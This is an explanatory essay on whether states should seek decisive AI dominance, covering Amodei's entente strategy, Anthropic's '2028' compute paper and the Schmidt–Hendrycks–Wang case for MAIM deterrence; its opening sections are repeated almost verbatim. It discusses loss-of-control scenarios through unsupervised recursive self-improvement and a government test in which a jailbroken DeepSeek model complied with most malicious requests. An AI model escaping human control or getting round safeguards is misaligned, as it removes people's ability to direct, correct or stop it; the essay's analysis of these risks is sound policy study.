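# Technology leaders who argue against seeking decisive AI dominance

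## What is decisive AI dominance, and why do some AI leaders want democracies to seek a lead?

Decisive AI dominance, also called a decisive advantage, is a lead in artificial intelligence large enough for one state to impose its will on rivals, who could not resist or catch up in time. No state has such a lead today. Governments and companies discuss it because many AI researchers expect superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A government with sole control of such systems could use them for weapons, espionage, cyberattacks and further AI research all at once.

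Some technology leaders want democracies to get ahead of authoritarian states, above all China, and stay there. Others think no state should seek a decisive advantage, because the attempt would provoke rivals and raise the risk of loss of control, meaning that people could no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Several people who warn against dominance also want their own country to lead in AI. Whether those positions conflict depends on what "lead" means.

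### Ahead, superior, or beyond challenge

A state is ahead in AI at a given time if its systems are better than its rivals'. Analysts usually express the gap in months, and it can close. Being ahead does not by itself indicate who would win a war.

A state is superior when it has turned its lead into forces strong enough that it would probably win a fight, though the loser could still do it terrible harm. The United States has had far stronger conventional forces than Russia since the 1990s but cannot dictate to it, because Russia kept its nuclear weapons.

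A state has a decisive advantage only if no rival can challenge it. A government would have one, for example, if its AI could switch off any rival's electricity, payments and military communications at will, and every rival was years away from a defence. Rivals would have no effective response and no time to develop one. "Winning the AI race" can refer to this or to a milder advantage, and a speaker can shift from the mildest meaning to the most extreme while using the same phrase.

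In a 2025 paper on superintelligence and national strategy, Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang divide the extreme case further, by whether the rival's nuclear weapons still work as a deterrent. They use "strategic monopoly" for one state's complete dominance, including over rivals' nuclear deterrents. A state would have it if, for example, its AI could locate every enemy missile submarine and launcher and destroy them all before any could fire. They use "subnuclear dominance" for an advantage that subdues rivals without cancelling their nuclear deterrents. A cyberweapon that could black out a rival's cities and paralyse its army would give a state this kind of dominance. The rival's missiles would still work, so the dominant state could push the rival only until its government might become desperate enough to use them.

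### Deterrence and the disarming first strike

Deterrence works when a state holds back from attacking because it expects retaliation to hurt it more than the attack would help it. With nuclear weapons, the threat is credible only if enough of them would survive the enemy's first strike, which is why nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines and watch for launches with satellites. When two states can each absorb an attack and still destroy the other, neither can gain by starting a nuclear war. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction, or MAD. A disarming first strike would destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could fire them. Even the prospect of one is dangerous, because a government that fears losing its weapons has a reason to use them early. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic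 Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how often experts and officials now use those years as a guide to superintelligence. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version of the argument in the 2025 paper, treats the pursuit of nuclear monopoly as the unstable phase of that history and MAD as the stable one.

AI matters to nuclear deterrence because much of deterrence depends on hiding weapons and detecting launches. A very capable AI might make progress on finding submarines, which are safe only while hidden, and on tampering with the satellites that launch warnings rely on.

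### The entente proposal

The best-known case for seeking a lead is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Most of the essay is about what "powerful AI" could do for health and poverty. He prefers this term to the more common "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, which means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

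In the essay, Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy or peace in the way he expects it to favour health. He worries that it may harm them instead, since it will probably improve propaganda and surveillance, two of the autocrat's main tools. He therefore wants democracies to have the advantage when powerful AI arrives, both so that autocracies cannot overpower them and so that they can act against human rights abuses inside autocracies.

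His "current guess" at how to get there is an "entente strategy", a name he took from a then forthcoming paper by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

1. A coalition of democracies secures the supply chain for AI, which consists chiefly of advanced chips and the machines that make them.
2. The coalition scales up its own AI quickly.
3. It blocks or delays adversaries' access to the same chips and equipment, so that the gap widens from both ends.
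4. It uses the resulting lead to build "robust military superiority". This is the stick.
5. It offers the benefits of powerful AI to a widening circle of countries in exchange for their support in promoting democracy. This is the carrot, which Amodei compares to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.

The last two steps are meant to work together. As more countries accept the offer, the remaining adversaries become isolated, until they are better off giving up and taking the benefits than competing with a stronger opponent. Amodei also expects a contest over information, in which democracies use better AI to counter propaganda from autocracies and give people living under them channels that their governments cannot block. If everything goes well, the result is an "eternal 1991", named after the year when the Soviet Union collapsed and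 liberal democracy seemed to have no serious rival left.

This passage uses "lead" in all its different senses. The coalition first seeks a clear advantage that may be "just a temporary one", then military superiority, and may finally turn that into a durable advantage. A temporary lead is a modest aim that the United States has arguably achieved already, but a permanent upper hand over every autocracy is much closer to a decisive advantage, even if Amodei hopes to reach it by persuasion as much as by force. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, a reply to the proposal, the physicist Max Tegmark noted that while Amodei and RAND say "entente", others who favour the strategy privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". Tegmark considers the strategy contrary to American security interests, whatever it is called.

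Parts of the programme have counterparts in American policy. In the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica*, a US official describes an "economic security coalition" of the same name, based on the view that security and technological edge are inseparable. The official speaks of races for innovation, market share and secure supply chains, which are close to the entente's first steps. The entente also has the further, harder aim of sharing AI's benefits in return for support of democracy.

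### The fear of AI-enabled autocracy

By January 2026, Amodei expected the world to face what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). That month, he made the darkest and strongest case for a democratic lead in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

Amodei first considers how autocrats could use AI against their own people. A dictator today needs soldiers, police and censors to carry out orders, and there are limits to how inhumane those people are willing to be. Amodei thinks AI could remove those limits. Swarms of autonomous drones could follow every citizen. Surveillance systems could read all of a country's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so outright. A personal AI agent that came to know someone over years could shape that person's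 opinions. He also describes a "virtual Bismarck", an AI that advises a ruler on how to combine these tools. Past tyrannies ended, but a population under this kind of regime might never be able to overthrow it.

The same tools can also be used against other countries. Amodei writes that if one country's military controlled a "country of geniuses" and nobody else had an equivalent, the others would be like mice at war with humans.

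Amodei then considers two reasons the danger might be smaller than it looks. The first is that nuclear weapons would still deter conquest, but he isn't sure they would. Powerful AI might find ways to detect and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. Even if the weapons stayed safe, an attacker might bet that the defender wouldn't use them, since it is unclear whether a democracy would start a nuclear war over a drone swarm. A takeover by surveillance and propaganda alone might never reach a clear point at which to respond with nuclear weapons. Amodei presents these as possibilities and argues that the stakes are too high to assume they are impossible. In the terms defined above, he fears that an autocracy could reach strategic monopoly, or could get most of what it wanted from subnuclear dominance.

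The other reason for calm is that defences will improve along with attacks. Drones can fight drones, and better AI can patch software as well as break it. Amodei accepts this, provided the defender has AI of comparable power. But he doubts that a balance of power in AI would last, because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces its successors. If each generation helps to build the next, the leader's margin may grow until nobody can catch up. Even a stable balance would not satisfy him, because the world could settle into rival spheres, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with no power able to conquer the others and each repressing its own people.

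Amodei thinks it is impossible to get everyone to stop developing powerful AI. The recipe is simple, the military and economic value is enormous, and he sees no meaningful way to enforce a halt on authoritarian states, which would carry on if democracies stopped. He does think democracies could delay autocracies by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years. This would give democracies a buffer, which they could use to build AI more carefully. He returned to the speed of development in his autumn 2026 essays on pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI advances so that safety work can keep up.

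I take the buffer to be the most important part of the argument.

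## What is decisive AI dominance, and why do some AI leaders want democracies to seek a lead?

Decisive AI dominance, or a decisive advantage, is a lead in artificial intelligence large enough for one state to impose its will on rivals, who could not resist or catch up in time. No state has such a lead today. Governments and companies discuss it because many AI researchers expect superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A government with sole control of such systems could use them to develop weapons, spy, launch cyberattacks and advance AI research all at once.

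Some technology leaders want democracies to get ahead of authoritarian states, above all China, and stay there. Others hold that no state should seek a decisive advantage, because the attempt would provoke rivals and raise the risk of loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Several people who warn against dominance also want their own country to lead in AI, and whether those positions conflict depends on what "lead" means.

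### Ahead, superior, or beyond challenge

A state is ahead in AI when its systems are better than its rivals' at a given time. Analysts usually express the gap in months, and it can close. A lead alone does not show who would win a war.

A state is superior when it has used its lead to build stronger forces and would probably win a fight, though the loser could still do it terrible harm. The United States has had far stronger conventional forces than Russia since the 1990s and still cannot dictate to Moscow, because Russia kept its nuclear weapons.

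A state has a decisive advantage only if no rival can challenge it. For example, a government would have one if its AI could switch off any rival's electricity, payments and military communications at will, and every rival was years away from a defence. "Winning the AI race" can refer to this or to milder advantages, so a speaker can shift from the mildest meaning to the most extreme while using the same words.

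In a 2025 paper on superintelligence and national strategy, Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang divide the extreme case in two, depending on whether the rival's nuclear weapons still deter attack. They call one state's complete dominance, including over rivals' nuclear deterrents, a "strategic monopoly". A state would have one if, for example, its AI could locate every enemy missile submarine and launcher and destroy them all before any could fire. "Subnuclear dominance" is an advantage that subdues rivals without cancelling their nuclear deterrents. A cyberweapon that could black out a rival's cities and paralyse its army might be enough. The rival's missiles would still work, so the dominant state could push only until the rival's government might become desperate enough to use them.

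### Deterrence and the disarming first strike

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation that the attacker expects would outweigh any gain. A nuclear threat is credible only if enough weapons would survive the enemy's first attack, which is why nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines and watch for launches with satellites. When two states can each absorb an attack and still destroy the other, neither can gain by starting a nuclear war, a condition strategists call mutual assured destruction, or MAD. A disarming first strike is an attack that destroys the enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can fire them. Even the prospect of one is dangerous, because a government that fears losing its weapons has a reason to use them early. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949, and experts and officials often use those years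 as a guide to superintelligence, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version of the 2025 paper's argument, describes the pursuit of nuclear monopoly as the unstable phase of that history and MAD as the stable one.

Much of nuclear deterrence depends on submarines staying hidden and satellites giving reliable warning of a launch. A very capable AI might make it easier to find the submarines and tamper with the satellites.

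### The entente proposal

The best-known case for seeking a lead is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Most of the essay is about what "powerful AI" could do for health, poverty and work. Powerful AI is his preferred term for AGI, or artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

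Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy or peace in the way he expects it to favour health. He worries that it might do the opposite, since it will probably improve propaganda and surveillance, two of the main tools of autocrats. He therefore wants democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, so that autocracies cannot overpower them and so that they can prevent human rights abuses inside autocracies.

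His "current guess" at how to get there is an "entente strategy", which shares its name with a then-forthcoming paper from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

1. A coalition of democracies secures the supply chain for AI, chiefly advanced chips and the machines that make them.
2. The coalition scales up its own AI quickly.
3. It blocks or delays adversaries' access to the same chips and equipment, so that the gap widens from both ends.
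4. It uses AI to achieve "robust military superiority". This is the stick.
5. It offers the benefits of powerful AI to a widening circle of countries in exchange for their support in promoting democracy. This is the carrot, which Amodei compares to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.

Amodei expects that as more countries accept the offer, the remaining adversaries will become isolated, until they are better off giving up the contest and taking the benefits than continuing to compete with a stronger opponent. He also expects democracies to use better AI to counter autocracies' propaganda and to give people there information channels that their governments cannot block. If everything goes well, the result is an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have no serious rival left.

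The passage covers every meaning of "lead". The coalition first seeks a clear advantage that may be "just a temporary one", then military superiority, which it may eventually turn into something durable. A temporary lead is a modest aim, and the United States arguably has one already. But a permanent upper hand over every autocracy is much closer to a decisive advantage, even if Amodei hopes to reach it by persuasion as much as by force. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark noted that while Amodei and RAND say "entente", others privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". He considers the strategy contrary to American security interests, whatever it is called.

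Parts of the entente's programme have counterparts in American policy. In the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica*, a US official describes an "economic security coalition" of the same name, based on the view that security and technological edge are inseparable. The official speaks of races for innovation, market share and secure supply chains, which are similar to the entente's first steps.

### The fear of AI-enabled autocracy

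Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by January 2026 Amodei expected the world to face what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two. That month, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he presented the darkest and strongest version of the case for a democratic lead.

Amodei first considers how autocrats could use AI against their own citizens. A dictator today needs people to carry out orders, and there are limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. He thinks AI could remove those limits. Swarms of autonomous drones could follow every citizen. Surveillance systems could read all of a country's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so outright. A personal AI agent that came to know someone over years could shape that person's opinions. He adds a "virtual Bismarck", an AI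 that advises a ruler on how to combine these tools. His fear differs from ordinary worries about bad government because people under such a regime might never be able to overthrow it.

A country could also use the same tools against other countries. Amodei writes that if only one country's military controlled AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses," other countries would be like mice at war with humans.

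Amodei considers two reasons the danger might be smaller than it looks. One is that nuclear weapons would still deter conquest, but he is not sure they would. Powerful AI might find ways to detect and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. Even if the weapons stayed safe, an attacker might gamble that the defender wouldn't use them, since it is unclear whether a democracy would start a nuclear war over a drone swarm. A takeover by surveillance and propaganda alone might never give the defender a clear moment to respond with nuclear weapons. He presents these as possibilities, and argues that the stakes are too high to assume they won't happen. In the terms Schmidt and his co-authors use, he fears that an autocracy could reach strategic monopoly, or could get most of what it wanted through subnuclear dominance.

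Amodei accepts the other reason for calm, that defences will improve along with attacks, only if the defender has AI of comparable power. He also doubts that a balance of power in AI would last, because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces its successors. If each generation helps to build the next, the leader's margin may grow until nobody can catch up. Even a stable balance would not satisfy him, because the world could settle into rival spheres, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with no power able to conquer the others and each free to repress its own people.

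One could answer all this by proposing that everyone stop. Amodei thinks that impossible. The recipe for powerful AI is simple, its military and economic value is enormous, and he sees no meaningful way to enforce a halt on authoritarian states. What he does think feasible is a delay for one side. Denying chips and chipmaking equipment to autocracies for a few years would give democracies a buffer, which they could "spend" on building AI more carefully. (He returned to the question of speed in his essays of autumn 2026 on pacing, the deliberate limiting of how fast AI advances so that safety work can keep up.)

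Critics of racing say that competition makes developers careless. Amodei largely agrees, and describes a genuine tension between developing AI carefully and staying ahead of autocracies. He argues that a comfortable lead eases this tension, because a developer a year or two ahead can delay without falling behind, while one only a few weeks ahead cannot. Anyone who rejects the entente therefore needs to explain how else developers would get time for safety work.

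Amodei is also more worried about the democracies themselves than he was in the 2024 essay. AI tools need few operators, so a government could use them against its own citizens without the cooperation of thousands of soldiers and officials. He counts AI companies, including his own, among the possible threats. He would let democracies use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries, and he rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda altogether. These limits partly answer the objection that a dominant coalition would be dangerous whoever ran it, but they depend on governments accepting constraints when their power is greatest.

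In its report on the January essay, The Decoder noted that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract. Export controls do hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. That is a reason to check the company's factual claims carefully, but it doesn't affect whether AI could make a dictatorship permanent.

### Compute and the "2028" paper

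Most of those factual claims are in Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published on 14 May 2026 that uses the argument to propose US government policy. The paper focuses on compute, the processing power, supplied by specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. According to an analysis of manufacturers' plans that Anthropic cites, the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4% as much total processing performance as the American company NVIDIA in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic also cites an estimate of the compute available to each country's AI developers, which is a different measure from manufacturers' output. On that estimate, the United States would have roughly 11 times as much as China if Washington tightened its restrictions.

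American models are nonetheless only "at least several months" ahead, by the estimates that Anthropic accepts, which is a smaller lead than its view of compute would suggest. Anthropic attributes this partly to Chinese laboratories' world-class talent, but mostly to their access to restricted chips and American models. Chinese developers obtain the chips by smuggling or use them in data centres abroad; in one case, American prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. They also use thousands of fraudulent accounts with American companies for distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic argues that if both kinds of access were cut off, it "may be possible" to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Chinese laboratories would then not match American models released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

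How convincing this is depends on how much of China's progress comes through the leaks. If most of it comes from skilled researchers with clever methods, tighter controls will delay China less than Anthropic hopes. The company responds that finding better methods also takes compute, because it requires many experiments, and that compute will matter even more as AI does more of the research. It therefore asks for stricter chip controls, action against distillation, and support for exports of American AI.

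Anthropic cites its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, to show how AI affects cyber power. The model, released to selected partners in April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. With access to it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic writes that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to penetrate American infrastructure further. On military power, the company notes that the Chinese armed forces already use DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It expects governments to be able to field new AI capabilities in weeks, whereas older military technologies took years. In its favourable scenario for 2028, America's "overwhelming AI advantage" deters aggression. In the unfavourable one, Chinese models trail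 by only a few months, and China's faster adoption of AI shifts the balance of power in its favour.

Anthropic also makes the safety argument, with evidence. It expects a close race to push American and Chinese companies to release models without prudent testing, and to make governments reluctant to regulate. It adds that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions, and that only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a US government test that used a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. These numbers support the claim that it matters who leads, but they are weaker evidence on whether a leader would slow down, since an American company two years ahead of China would still have American competitors close behind. In the January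 essay, Amodei proposes common regulation within the democracies to address this, but concedes that American policymakers have largely rejected it.

Anthropic expects an ongoing contest and rejects the idea of a "finish line" after which one side has conclusively won. Read strictly, that rules out a decisive advantage as the goal. But in its favourable scenario the lead is "commanding and expanding", and each gain brings more allies, talent and leverage. A lead that keeps expanding would eventually become decisive, even if no one planned it.

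In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published after the release of Mythos Preview, Amodei again emphasized the coalition. Its members would share chips and deny them to adversaries, coordinate safety rules, and defend each other with AI-powered drones, cyberdefences and intelligence. Any country that met the coalition's standards could join, and ideally the whole world would. He wrote that a nation three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War.

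Amodei thinks export controls can hold China back for a few years at most, because it will eventually build its own chips. The buffer must therefore end either in a bargain that China accepts or in a lead that has grown too large to challenge. This is a difficulty for the strategy, because a Chinese government that believed the comparison with the swordsmen would have strong reasons to act before it knew which outcome was coming.

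The best-known opponents of a bid for dominance start there. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has long urged the United States to compete hard in AI and now argues that a grab for monopoly would invite attack. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, introduced the paper in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025). He also described its proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which a state that bids for AI dominance must expect rivals to disable its project. Wang led the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared and is now chief AI officer of Meta. In that role he has warned that superintelligence is arriving and that humanity may lose control, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Superintelligence is arriving*. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who calls for international cooperation on AI,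 stopped running the laboratory day to day in August 2026 to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Pichai and Hassabis (2026), in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, presented the move as a chance for him to concentrate on shaping the future of AGI.

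## Why do Eric Schmidt and his co-authors say a bid for dominance would backfire?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* introduced in March 2025, Schmidt, Hendrycks and Wang argued against an idea that had support in Washington. In November 2024 a congressional commission had proposed a national drive to build superintelligence before any rival, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs. According to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025), congressional policymakers were considering the idea the following March, when the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the global AI race the "new Manhattan Project".

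The authors' central objection is that rivals would not let such a project finish.

### Why rivals would act first

Schmidt and his co-authors expect that if rivals see a state racing towards superintelligence, they will disable the project before it succeeds, because they will see either possible outcome as a threat to their survival. If the state kept control of the system, it might gain a strategic monopoly and be able to dictate terms to its rivals. Losing control of it would endanger everyone, including the state that built it.

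Part of the argument is about speed. The authors expect a state in a hurry to start an "intelligence recursion", their term for recursive self-improvement with no people involved. In their example, a developer makes 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. That is nominally the labour of a million researchers, but the authors base their argument on only a tenfold speed-up overall, which would fit a decade of progress into a year. A rival that reached the same starting point six months later would be five years of progress behind. The authors therefore think that even a small lead, which would matter little in ordinary competition, could frighten a government into acting.

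The same speed makes control harder. Schmidt and his co-authors think a recursion run at full speed with today's safeguards would probably end in a loss of control. Safeguards work only some of the time on present systems, and developers could not rehearse the later stages of a recursion, because a failed rehearsal might itself be the catastrophe. The co-authors compare the job to steering a large institution, which needs constant correction to keep it from drifting from its purpose, and they doubt that anyone will find a one-off technical fix. A recursion is the danger that a bid for dominance would bring on directly, but they also describe slower ways to lose control. A country could come to depend so heavily on AI in its economy and armed forces that it could not realistically switch the systems off, or one person could release a capable agent without safeguards.

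Schmidt and his co-authors argue that a bid for AI dominance becomes more dangerous to the bidder as it gets closer to success, because rivals have both a motive and the means to stop it. Chinese officials who dismissed the idea of runaway AI could still fear an American monopoly, and those who trusted American intentions could still fear American mistakes. Both groups would want to act early, since it might be too late once the project succeeded. Schmidt and his co-authors think China could act, because hackers, insiders and, at the extreme, missiles can all disable a large data centre.

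This is a good argument about motives but weaker as a prediction of what rivals will do. For the prediction to hold, a rival has to know about the project, believe that superintelligence is near, and prefer sabotage to bargaining or to speeding up its own work. It also has to decide how large a lead it can accept, because the claim that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage" doesn't specify how large. Critics of MAIM have disputed all of these points.

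### Compton's three in a million

Competition also changes how much danger a government will tolerate. Schmidt and his co-authors use the example of the first atomic test in 1945, which some Manhattan Project scientists feared might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what risk of that would be acceptable, and Compton said three in a million. Calculations put the real risk below that limit, and the test went ahead. Germany had already surrendered, so nobody had to weigh the risk of igniting the atmosphere against the risk of losing the war to Hitler.

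Recalling the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", the authors think officials in a race for superintelligence might accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. A 10% risk would be more than 33,000 times Compton's limit. The danger, which the authors call "global Russian roulette", grows with the number of countries racing. If two countries each ran an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one of them lost control would be 19%. With three countries, it would be 27%.

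The comparison is limited because physicists could calculate whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and nobody can do the equivalent calculation for superintelligence. The double-digit figure, which the authors do not derive, is their guess at how much risk frightened officials might accept. The lack of a calculation arguably makes matters worse, because two governments could honestly disagree by a factor of ten about the same project's risk. The builder would go ahead on its own estimate, and the rival would use a different one to decide whether to attack.

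### When would sabotage pay?

A simple calculation makes the rival's choice easier to examine. It is an illustration and does not come from the authors. Sabotage pays when

*s*(*wD* + *lL*) > *C*

Here *s* is the chance the sabotage works. If nobody interferes, the project has a chance *w* of giving its owner a controlled monopoly and a chance *l* of ending in lost control. *D* and *L* are the harms the rival would suffer in those two cases, and *C* is what the rival would lose by carrying out the sabotage, including through any retaliation.

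Take *s* = 0.5, *w* = 0.3, *l* = 0.1, *D* = 100, *L* = 200 and *C* = 10. The expected harm is 30 from the monopoly and 20 from lost control, for a total of 50. Sabotage works half the time, so the expected gain from trying it is 25. That is well above the cost of 10, so the rival attacks. Changing one number at a time gives the following results.

| Change | Expected gain | Cost | Does sabotage pay? |
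|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 10 | Yes |
| The builder removes all risk of losing control (*l* = 0) | 15 | 10 | Yes |
| The rival has nothing to fear from a controlled monopoly (*D* = 0) | 10 | 10 | Break-even |
| Sabotage works one time in five (*s* = 0.2) | 10 | 10 | Break-even |
| Retaliation triples the cost (*C* = 30) | 25 | 30 | No |

On these numbers, perfect safety would not protect the project, because the rival would still fear being dominated by a system that worked as intended. Reassuring the rival about how the builder would use its power would help more, but only if the rival believed it, and a state openly seeking a monopoly would struggle to convince it. For the builder, sabotage that works half the time cuts the chance of a controlled monopoly from 30% to 15%, and the builder may also face a conflict.

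Whether Schmidt and his co-authors are right depends most on the last row of the table. If sabotage could lead to war between nuclear powers, *C* might be far higher than 30, and a rival might accept the risk instead of attacking. The formula also compares sabotage only with doing nothing, and it treats a successful attack as final, although a rich state could repair its data centres and start again. A government that expected to cause only a few months' delay would see much less gain from sabotage.

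### The strategies the authors reject

Schmidt and his co-authors compare their plan with three others. The loosest is the hands-off strategy, under which governments would place no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models. Its supporters oppose compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities because these might slow American companies and let China win. They also oppose export controls on chips and want American companies to keep publishing the weights of advanced models, the files that let anyone run and modify them. The strategy is based on the assumption that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Schmidt and his co-authors think AI gives attackers the advantage in biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where an attacker needs to succeed only once, and they do not consider the strategy credible on national security grounds.

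A voluntary moratorium would halt development, either at once or when tests showed that a model had some hazardous ability, such as hacking or operating on its own. The authors object that armed forces want those abilities, so a test result meant to trigger a pause would make the model more attractive to them. They also see no way to verify a halt. Each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret, and would carry on itself. They expect any treaty to fail without a threat of force behind it. Their own plan also depends on states finding out what their rivals are doing, since a state cannot sabotage a project it has not detected. But its main advantage over a treaty is that it does not need the rival's consent.

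The commission proposed the monopoly strategy. As Schmidt and his co-authors picture it, Washington would use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to channel AI chips to a compound in the American desert. Top researchers would work there on superintelligence, and a large fraction of them would have to be Chinese nationals, because so many of the best people in the field are. Satellites could easily find the compound, and missiles could hit it. Schmidt and his co-authors ask why China would wait quietly for either American dictates or a loss of control that killed Chinese citizens along with everyone else.

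They also diagram the project's possible outcomes. Only one path ends with the United States crushing China. For that to happen, China must leave the project alone, the United States must outpace China, the engineers must keep control of the recursion, and the AI must produce a superweapon. Even if each step had a 70% chance once the earlier ones had gone well (these odds are again illustrative), all four would happen only 24% of the time. Other paths end with the United States crushed, with everyone dead, or with a severe international crisis. The crisis could come even if the United States outpaced China and kept control of the AI. Without a superweapon, the balance of power would hardly change, and China would still have seen the United States try for a monopoly.

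Schmidt and his co-authors also classify a "CERN for AI" as a monopoly. Under this proposal, an international consortium would lead the development of advanced AI, much as many countries jointly run CERN, the European physics laboratory. They liken it to the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, but dismiss it too quickly, remarking that policymakers have shown less interest in it. The label is accurate, since a consortium might well hold a monopoly on advanced AI. But the case against a national project depends on what excluded rivals would fear, and China would have much less to fear from a laboratory that it helped to run. The risk of losing control would remain, as would the problem of states left outside, but Schmidt and his co-authors would need to argue those objections separately against proposals like the one that Hassabis has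 supported.

Instead of a bid for dominance, Schmidt and his co-authors propose a three-part "Multipolar Strategy". States would deter bids for dominance by threatening sabotage, keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and rogue states, and strengthen their own economies and armed forces, partly by making chips and drones at home. Although their paper is known for its warning against a race, the three men want the United States to compete hard in AI. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the plan, promotes it as a way "to ensure U.S. leadership". Schmidt and Wang can therefore call for America to be ahead without contradicting the paper, unless they ask for the kind of lead that they said rivals should sabotage.

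### What Schmidt says elsewhere

Schmidt had worked on technological competition with China for years before the paper. From 2018 to 2021 he led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary federal advisory body (Goldman, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's AI Expo serves up visions of war*). In the Hoover Institution's *Eric Schmidt Talks About The Great Sino-US Tech War* (2021), he explained as the commission's chairman how the United States could win that competition. The same year he co-founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that grew out of the commission. He chairs it and is its major funder. Addressing Congress on its behalf in *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2023), he said its purpose was to strengthen America's long-term competitiveness.

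Schmidt had also worried about deterrence for some time before the paper. In an essay on AI and national security, Schmidt (2022) warned that AI might disrupt the basic premises of nuclear deterrence. Patricia Jaworek of the Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that he was alarmed that "we do not have a theory of deterrence going forward", in remarks that referred to *The Age of AI*, his 2021 book with Henry Kissinger and Daniel Huttenlocher. MAIM is an attempt at such a theory. Goldman credits the doctrine to that book, but the 2025 authors presented it as new (quoted in Fortune, 2025). In December 2024, Schmidt called the point at which AI systems can improve themselves dangerous and said that someone must be ready to shut them down, according to Fortune (2024).

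Schmidt's testimony to a U.S. House committee on 9 April 2025, a month after the paper came out, is much harder to reconcile with it. He said the industry believed superintelligence could arrive within a decade, and added, "It is crucial that America get there first." He said that if China got there first, the global balance of power would change in ways nobody could predict or deal with, and that this concerned him more than Taiwan did.

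Schmidt described to Congress how frightening a Chinese superintelligence would be for Americans, and officials in Beijing could say the same about an American one. In the paper, this kind of fear leads a government to sabotage its rival, so the country that gets close to superintelligence first should expect an attack. Schmidt did not draw that conclusion when he spoke to Congress.

Schmidt's submission for the hearing, *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025), is more mixed. He wrote "We are in a race, and we must win", headed his conclusion "Securing American Dominance in the 21st Century", and described clear leadership in AI as necessary for American military superiority. But he also called for channels between Washington and Beijing to address shared dangers such as AI-enabled bioterrorism and accidental escalation, and he warned that China might achieve "a monopoly leadership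 position". He does not mention the paper. He comes closest to explaining how the two positions fit together when he says that the United States must "compete vigorously while managing these risks".

One can read this charitably. The hearing was about electricity for data centres, and Schmidt was there to persuade legislators to provide much more of it. The estimate he found most likely was 29 additional gigawatts by 2027 and another 67 by 2030. Talk of a race is a good way to get a committee's attention, and by "dominance" he may have meant a strong lead in technology and industry, which the paper supports. That reading fits most of the written testimony, but it fits the sentence about superintelligence less well because, according to the paper, being first to superintelligence may be enough to make a lead permanent.

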